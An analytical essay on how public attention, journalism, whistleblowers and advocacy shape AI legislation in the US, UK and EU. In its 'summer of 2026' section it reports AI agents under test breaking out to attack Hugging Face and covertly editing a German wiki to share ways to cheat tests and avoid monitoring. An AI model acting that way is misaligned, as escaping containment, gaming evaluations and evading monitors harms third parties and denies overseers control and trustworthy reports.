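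A campaign that expects an AI accident should therefore have its bill written beforehand. But AI bills become outdated. A draft that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them may miss the models that matter two years later, so someone has to keep updating it while no one is paying attention. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence gives Congress one option that is already drafted, whatever its present chances of passing. If it were the only bill ready after an accident, a frightened Congress might pass it, or might reject a permanent ban and pass nothing.

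Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) explains why policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. A small group of officials and companies can hold a policy monopoly, which depends on control of the institutions that make decisions and a favourable public image of the subject. American nuclear power had both in the 1950s, when a friendly congressional committee oversaw it and the public associated it with progress. Critics later attacked that image by talking about accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. Each success drew in more critics. Orders for new reactors had dried up before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, though rising costs were also a major reason.

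This would predict years of small adjustments to AI law, followed by a lot of legislation at once. If AI capabilities keep growing while the rules stay the same, the eventual correction should be bigger, and lawmakers will write it more hastily. It also helps explain the fight over federal preemption, since critics who lose in Washington can try again in Sacramento or Albany only while states can still pass their own AI laws.

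### Quiet politics

All three accounts treat public attention as something that comes and goes. Pepper Culpepper asked who gains when the public isn't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide who can buy a company against its managers' wishes, so they matter a great deal to managers, but few other people find them interesting. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Politicians and the few journalists who covered the subject relied on managers for expertise, and managers sat on the working groups that drafted the rules.

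Culpepper found that these advantages shrank when an issue became prominent. Politicians who expect voters to notice have a reason to learn the subject and overrule industry experts. Business can still win, but it has to do so in open debate, where being the only side with expertise helps less.

AI safety looks close to an ideal case for quiet politics, because the subject is technical and a handful of companies hold most of the expertise and much of the evidence about their models' dangers. Reporters may cover the vote on a safety bill, and thousands of people may call their representatives about it, but very few will follow the later argument over what counts as a serious incident or who qualifies as an independent auditor. A company that loses the vote can regain much of what it lost by influencing these definitions. To prevent that, the public would have to follow that argument too, or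 at least listen to someone who follows it on their behalf.

### The public as thermostat

Passing a law can also reduce the pressure for the next one. Christopher Wlezien set out this idea in 1995, comparing the public to a thermostat that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it has warmed up. The equation is

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they ask for. If R is negative, they want less than they have. Wlezien found the pattern in American opinion on defence spending, where support for further increases fell after spending rose, and also across a group of social programmes.

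If people want AI rules with a strictness of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and current rules are at 20, the gap R is 60. A new law that raises strictness to 50 cuts R to 30, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. If the government closes half of the remaining gap every year, R falls from 60 to 30, then 15, then 7.5, and campaigners find it harder to mobilise people for each successive step.

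AI may change before that happens. Suppose more capable models lead people to want 10 points more strictness each year. R then falls from 60 to 40, 30 and 25, and approaches 20, so some demand for regulation remains as long as the technology keeps advancing.

However, people can only react to the policy they know about. Annenberg's question on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI comes close to measuring R, and the "too little" share didn't fall between spring and summer 2026. Few respondents can have known much about the state safety laws already in force, so this is weak evidence about whether the thermostat works for AI. A well-publicised federal law would be a better test, but it would also be riskier for campaigners. If the law raised real strictness from 20 to 30 but the public believed strictness had reached 50, measured demand would drop to 30 while the true gap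 was still 50. A developer that expects regulation sooner or later therefore has a strong reason to support a law like that early, especially if it also preempts state laws.

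## Journalists and whistleblowers

Much of what matters about a frontier AI system is at first known only to a few dozen employees, and people can't react to what they haven't heard about. Journalists and whistleblowers make this information public. An employee shows a reporter a document or describes a meeting, and the reporter publishes the story. Officials, customers and rival companies then have to decide how to respond, including whether to act at all.

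Publication can change behaviour even when the officials in charge already knew the facts. A regulator can take no action on an embarrassing report for months, but that becomes uncomfortable once voters know about the report. Sometimes the threat of publication is enough, because an executive who receives a reporter's questions would like to be able to say, before the story runs, that the company has fixed the problem.

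Platformer's 2024 article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how insiders come to speak out. A company sets up a safety team, executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and some staff go to a reporter or sign an open letter. The company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. If this pattern is typical, reporters mostly hear from people who have already lost the argument inside the company, often long after the problem would have been easiest to fix.

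### An experiment on real news coverage

Editors tend to cover what people are already talking about, so it is hard to tell whether the coverage causes any of the talk. King, Schneer and White avoided this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017) by persuading American news outlets to run some of their stories at randomly chosen times. They recruited 48 outlets, mostly small, and 33 took part in the main experiments.

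Each experiment covered one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a specific subject within that area and prepared articles on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for the outlets to publish their articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal. The researchers then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

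On the first day, the articles raised the number of posts by 19.4%, or about 4,400. The effect shrank daily and was gone by about the sixth day. In total, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, an increase of 10.4% over the whole week, which is a lot for about three small outlets. The paper's headline figure of 62.7% compares the week's extra posts with the volume on one ordinary day, about 21,000 posts. More people also posted, and the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the ideological slant of the articles.

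The experiment didn't measure anything beyond Twitter, such as whether legislators noticed the extra posts, so it can't show whether any of this affects policy. The extra discussion faded within a week, while passing a bill takes months. AI wasn't one of the 11 areas studied. The design also ruled out breaking news and favoured quiet weeks, so a scandal could have a very different effect. When the researchers looked informally at a surprise New York Times story on fracking and drinking water, they found that discussion of water quality had jumped by more than 300% for a day.

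King later worked with a major outlet on four more experiments. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) found that the outlet had only limited influence on what people knew and thought. Journalists seem to be better at influencing which issues people think about, known as agenda-setting, than at changing their conclusions. Agenda-setting may be more useful for AI safety, since most Americans already want more AI regulation but few give it much thought.

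### Two quick retreats

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity clause. Within a week, OpenAI was releasing former employees from their promises.

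Publicity almost certainly caused this retreat, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection and OpenAI had shown no sign of dropping the clause on its own. But the retreat cost the company little money, because by Altman's account it had never actually carried out the threat to take anyone's equity.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and promised not to enforce them against people with safety concerns. Five senators wrote to Altman that summer, but by August 2026 advocates were still asking Congress for a law to protect AI whistleblowers.

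On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The document, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, before the article was published.

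Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the following day and demanded Meta's drafts and the names of the people responsible. By the end of the month Meta had said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. The leaked Meta document also helped prompt the Federal Trade Commission to order seven companies in September, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. In October Hawley introduced a bill to keep minors off AI companions, but Congress passed no such law that year.

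### The summer of 2026

The disclosures of summer 2026 concerned more dangerous behaviour, which OpenAI couldn't fix by rewriting a document. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July and OpenAI published its own account on 21 July, according to the footnotes of a letter from Rep. Casar's office.

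On 4 September, Reuters reported an earlier case in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter. OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used as a message board to swap ways to cheat on tests and avoid monitoring. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for stray AI agents. The researchers couldn't tell from the edits what OpenAI knew, but people familiar with the matter then told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet.

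OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament urged the EU's AI Office to use its new powers. In a letter sent to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) called the episode an unprecedented failure of safeguards.

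Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned the day before. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many of them were franker in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Coxon had disclosed a belief rather than a document, and because colleagues confirmed it under their own names, he was hard to dismiss as a disgruntled ex-employee.

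The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically risky models. But the article appeared four days after the resignation, and senators rarely write a bill that quickly. More likely, they already had the bill and the post gave them a good week to promote it.

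At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Two days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as proof that self-policing fails. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared.

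Twenty House Democrats asked that in a letter of 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also urged OpenAI to continue a pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said the same day that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. These look like real safety improvements, but the breach alone gave OpenAI good reason to make them, so it's hard to say how much the publicity added.

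The letters could not be enforced because Democrats were in the minority. OpenAI had answered an August letter from Casar and dozens of colleagues but had not released the logs they wanted, according to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Nolan reports that Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November. They won, so they will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

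### How the Grok scandal became a law

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, went further and ended in a ban. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photos on the site. Many replied to women's photos by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Reporters could cover this without a leak. Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes in early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. That estimate includes images of people in underwear and swimwear, while The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) mentions only "thousands of nude images".

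X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and on 12 January the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the EU's law on online platforms.

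European lawmakers also had a bill in front of them, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to amend the AI Act, largely by delaying duties that would otherwise begin in August 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments each added to their versions a ban on nudification, the use of AI to undress people in pictures. They agreed on a joint version in May. It came into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban itself has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

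Under the AI Act ban quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that creates or alters lifelike pictures, video or sound to show a recognisable person's intimate parts, or to show the person in sexual acts, without that person's explicit consent. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. General image tools can stay on the market only with adequate safeguards, such as software that detects abuse, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

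The ban came less than a year after the first reports, whereas the original AI Act took more than three years just to get from proposal to entry into force. One reason for the speed is that the victims were identifiable and the harm was easy to see. Women could show the photo they had posted next to the image Grok had made from it, and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was among the targets. Legislators didn't need an expert to explain the danger, so companies lost much of the advantage they have in quiet politics.

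The remedy was also easy to write and hard to oppose. The AI Act already listed eight forbidden practices (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*), so the drafters only had to add two clauses. Few respectable companies would lobby for the right to make nude images of people without their consent. Britain had announced plans for its own ban in December 2025, before the worst of the scandal, so European lawmakers didn't have to invent the idea. They might well have banned these tools eventually without the Grok scandal.

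But the open bill probably mattered most. Governments and companies wanted the Omnibus finished before August, when the duties they hoped to delay would have started, so a ban attached to it would pass with it. In Kingdon's terms, Grok supplied the problem when the policy window was already open for other reasons.

Outrage about Grok helped to win a narrow ban in the Omnibus, but the same law delayed much broader protections. That delay has no victims whom newspapers can photograph. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

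Enforcement started poorly. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short for a fair test. But an anonymous nudification site has much less to lose from bad publicity than X, which restricted Grok in January because it had to worry about users, advertisers and regulators.

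### What reporters miss

A reporter who wants to know about an AI system, and can't simply look at what it posts, usually needs an insider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee who knows about a problem has a 2% chance of telling a reporter, and that they decide independently. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. Now suppose that a few firings frighten the staff and halve each person's chance to 1%. The figures fall to 39% and 5%. A company can therefore keep a secret quite well by telling few people, and better still by making an example of someone. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the three researchers it fired and found disappearing messages in their chats with an outside safety researcher, which other employees will presumably remember before they next write to one.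 Real employees don't decide independently, though, and one person who speaks can embolden others, as Coxon did.

Outside experts have a similar problem. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, but limited them to roughly one week of events and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Reporters who rely on interviews and early briefings have some of the same incentive to be polite.

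Coverage also tends to arrive after the event. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The public learned of this on 29 September, when The New York Times published a report that The Straits Times also ran, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Publishing the emails in the spring might have helped to prevent the breach, but they might not have seemed like front-page news before it happened.

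Similar warnings can get very different amounts of attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with posts about similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon was less senior than Leike and made much the same argument. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and that posts can spread further simply because people keep seeing them. The volume of coverage is a poor guide to the size of a risk, since the danger surely didn't grow a hundredfold between February and September.

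Many of the organisations that pay for journalism about AI also have a stake in AI. Vox's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, 12 days after Vox first reported on the exit agreements. The New York Times, which reported the ignored warnings, has been suing OpenAI over copyright since December 2023. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't show that anyone slanted a story. Vox kept reporting on the agreements, and the Times had seen the employees' messages. But readers should probably trust a document more than an anonymous source's description, whoever paid for the article.

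Unreleased models are the hardest for journalists to cover. The public found out about the German wiki because OpenAI's agents happened to write on a public site. Outsiders would find no trace of agents that coordinated only on the company's own servers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it acknowledged that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. If OpenAI's own staff miss misbehaviour as a result, they won't be able to leak it to journalists.

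## Advocacy groups and the laws they tried to shape

After a scandal, legislators often want to do something about AI but don't know what. Advocacy groups try to bring them to a vote, usually one step at a time. Their staff ask for a meeting to brief the politician on the danger, then ask for a signature on a short statement. Signing takes a minute but makes it awkward to change sides later. Some signers go on to write an article or speak in a debate. Fewer put their names to an amendment, because that ties them to exact wording and may annoy their party leaders. If the amendment reaches the floor, the whole chamber votes on it.

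Members of the public can help advocacy groups by asking their representative first to meet with the group and later to vote a particular way. Political scientists have tested whether asking a representative to vote a particular way works.

### Emails, calls and votes

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran an early experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly split 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group, according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the American education group 50CAN. Bergan's *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023) reports that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

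Each targeted legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. So few emails might have had such an effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may seldom hear from three of them about the same bill.

The estimate is imprecise, though. If each group had 60 members and the votes were fairly evenly divided, the standard error of the difference would be about

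√(0.25/60 + 0.25/60) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points.

Bergan and Richard Cole ran a second experiment in Michigan in 2011, on a bill that would make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who agreed to help directly to their legislator. Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, as Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*. A target of 65 calls worked no better than 22, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference.

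If 66 calls to a legislator also have no more effect than 22 elsewhere, campaigns would gain more votes by spreading their calls across more legislators. With 660 volunteers making one call each, a group could make 22 calls to each of 30 legislators, for an expected gain of 30 × 0.12 = 3.6 votes. If it made 66 calls to each of ten legislators, the expected gain would be only 1.2 votes.

Neither bill was very prominent, and Bergan expects calls to have less effect on publicised, polarising issues. The results may apply to a technical AI bill in a state legislature, which could be similar enough. They are a much less reliable guide to a vote in Congress on overriding state AI laws, when the White House and the largest technology companies have taken sides.

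Members of Congress also hear from far more people, typically 1,000 to 1,500 a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* includes a model in which changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The estimate for Congress is very rough, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million. The model also treats every message as equally useful, which seems inconsistent with the Michigan result.

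Messages carry less weight with legislators when they are cheap to send. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that ten thousand emails now cost an interest group about as much as a hundred, and legislators' inboxes have filled with duplicates. Politicians also tend to discount people who disagree with them. When Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials an email about the minimum wage, the officials thought less of a writer whose view differed from their own. If the email cited a study, they were more likely to think the writer understood the issue.

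Most supporters of a campaign don't write to their representatives. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) describes an experiment that Britain's main anti-Brexit group ran in 2019 with 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with them. Within a week, 3,402 of them, just under 3%, had used the group's online tool to email their MP, according to the researchers' summary for the LSE. The share was this low even though they were already on the group's mailing list and the experiment took place during a national crisis.

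Frightening people may make them less likely to act. 50CAN describes an experiment by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, who sent climate messages to 101,451 people. Warnings about the recipients' health or food supply made them more concerned about climate change, but 13% to 15% fewer of them signed a petition. Nobody knows whether warnings of human extinction have the same effect, but AI campaigners' scariest message may not recruit the most callers.

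Advocates can also talk to legislators directly, but the experimental evidence is discouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran with good contacts briefed legislators in person on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they became no more likely to co-sponsor the bills. When a nonpartisan legislative staffer offered the same information to other legislators, their support rose by about 4 points. The other three experiments, which used emails and letters, also found no effect.

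Legislators seem wary of facts from someone who wants their vote, even when the facts are useful. A constituent's call instead shows them that someone in the district cares. But the experiments tested only brief contacts, and professional lobbyists would probably reply that their influence comes from relationships built over years.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, an advocacy group opposed to the development of superintelligence, has built its British campaign on briefing parliamentarians. It began approaching them in December 2024, with no existing contacts. Two staff members led most of the meetings, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group asked each politician to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and urges Britain to keep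 its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The supporters listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza of the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 46 signatories were therefore MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

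About three employees worked on the parliamentary campaign. Over 16 months, the yearly rate per worker was

125 × (12/16) / 3 ≈ 31,

or about one signature per worker every 12 days. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in total, and some of the others presumably helped with research, publicity and fundraising. Dividing by the whole staff brings the rate down to between 6 and 10 signatures per worker per year.

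About 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, so at that rate the meetings would account for roughly 78 of the 125 signatures. Most of the rest must have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting.

ControlAI persuaded half of the politicians it briefed, a much higher rate than the veteran's, but the two figures are not directly comparable. ControlAI asked for a signature on a general statement, while the veteran asked legislators to co-sponsor bills that cost money. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are also more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI had no control group, so nobody can tell how many would have signed without a briefing.

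ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which the assessment credits with about 5 to 10 signatures. A comparison with the American experiments, where the outcome was a vote, gives a rough idea of the yield:

| Campaign | Messages | Gain | Messages per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | About 3 per legislator | 20 points | 15 |
| Michigan calls | 22 per legislator | 12 points | About 180 |
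| ControlAI's UK emails | Over 10,000 in total | 5 to 10 signatures | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Each British email appears to have had little effect, but sending one took very little time. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that signing a pre-written letter takes about two minutes, so 1,000 to 2,000 of them would take 33 to 67 hours. A ControlAI worker needed about 12 calendar days per signature, or perhaps 60 hours of work. An hour of emailing therefore achieved roughly as much as an hour of professional lobbying. Emails may also have helped ControlAI get meetings, which would make them more effective than the table suggests.

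The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, less than half ControlAI's rate. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, needed many more staff for each signature, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The campaign had about 200,000 people writing letters and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

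The assessment's authors have ties to ControlAI, which they disclose and readers should take into account. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. They also warn that signatures aren't policy and that some of the politicians might have reached similar views anyway. Even so, they conclude that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective places to donate for people worried about extinction, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a count of signatures.

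### Five hundred and thirty meetings

AI companies had far more access to ministers than ControlAI, which was briefing backbenchers. According to the same assessment, government transparency records show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one such meeting. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

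These figures don't show that industry lobbied 530 times as hard. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so nobody knows how many backbenchers the companies also met. Ministers have ordinary reasons to talk to companies, including investment and public contracts, and a meeting doesn't prove influence.

In Britain, a group's influence depends heavily on which politicians it can reach. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and can usually count on a majority to defeat amendments it dislikes. One minister can therefore do more for a proposal by putting it in a bill than forty-six sympathetic MPs can by raising the subject. Pepper Culpepper found in his work on takeover rules that business does best when it supplies the expertise and few other people are watching, and a ministerial meeting about AI fits that description well.

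Money can help people get such meetings. In a 2016 experiment with 191 congressional offices in Washington, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group request meetings for its members. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request called the members campaign donors rather than just constituents.

### The kill switch that never got a vote

The British campaign's most concrete product was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed this "new clause 12" (NC12) in March 2026, and ControlAI had helped to draft it. Eleven MPs backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not.

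NC12 would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives its full text. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for a shutdown, and the minister would have had seven days to explain any shutdown to Parliament. NC12 mentions superintelligence only near the end, as one subject of a report that ministers would have had to publish every six months.

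On 16 June, MPs voted on three other amendments and passed the bill without voting on NC12 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A vote on NC12 would probably have made no difference, since MPs rejected the other three amendments by margins of between 84 and 178 votes.

The idea came back in September, when members of the House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused within days. Its reason, according to the BBC as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model were still available elsewhere. That is true of a model running abroad, but it is a weaker objection to NC12, which dealt with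 data centres and might have helped if a system running in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals.

In October, however, the government proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause is not a kill switch, but if Smith is right, it goes further than NC12 in some respects.

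ControlAI had spent months telling parliamentarians that this bill should cover dangerous AI. Its campaign may have made the ministers' response quicker or broader, but this evidence doesn't support giving it more credit than that. AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real companies that summer, which gave ministers a strong reason to act whether or not anyone had briefed them.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, at least in words. He told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI, and named four principles: control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and AI for good. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham traces the announcement to the government's AI Security Institute, talks with AI companies, and conversations with other leaders. The institute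 had just written to him that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them. Some people at the companies had told him intervention was needed.

Burnham wants countries to agree on these principles before Britain writes its own AI law. He hopes G20 countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for an AI bill, although Parliament's human rights committee called for one in September. ControlAI has already presented a full draft bill to Downing Street, so a missing draft does not explain the delay.

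There is a case for Burnham's order, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese and a British law could address only part of the problem. But the international route depends on President Trump, who told the UN in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If he blocks the compact, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law. Burnham did accept that governments may have to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

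### California's two attempts

Campaigners in the United States have made more progress, though mostly at the state level. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire independent auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model helped to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

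The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it. The three advocacy groups gathered support from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Hollywood actors, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, among others. OpenAI, Google, Meta, and many technology investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

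Both chambers passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and so could give the public a false sense of security. Small models can be dangerous, but that is usually a reason to add rules for them rather than to have none for large ones.

Because Governor Newsom could veto the bill, opponents needed to persuade only him, even after supporters had won majorities in both chambers. He also had reasons to listen to opponents that had little to do with voters' views on AI, since technology companies pay a lot of tax in California and can threaten to move. Polls commissioned by supporters had found large majorities in favor of the bill, but few Californians were likely to punish him for vetoing it.

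Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and who became one of the group's leaders. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built much of his next bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of dangers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

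The simplest explanation for the different result is that Wiener had removed the provisions the industry most disliked. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits or a shutdown capability, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. Most of the large companies had also just signed an EU code of practice with similar duties, so complying in California would cost them little extra.

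Public pressure probably still mattered, but earlier and less directly. Without the fight over SB 1047, Newsom would have had little reason to commission the report. Once he had commissioned it, rejecting a bill based on his own experts' advice would have been awkward. SB 1047 also made SB 53 look moderate. A shift in public opinion is a less likely explanation, since Californians already favoured regulation before the veto.

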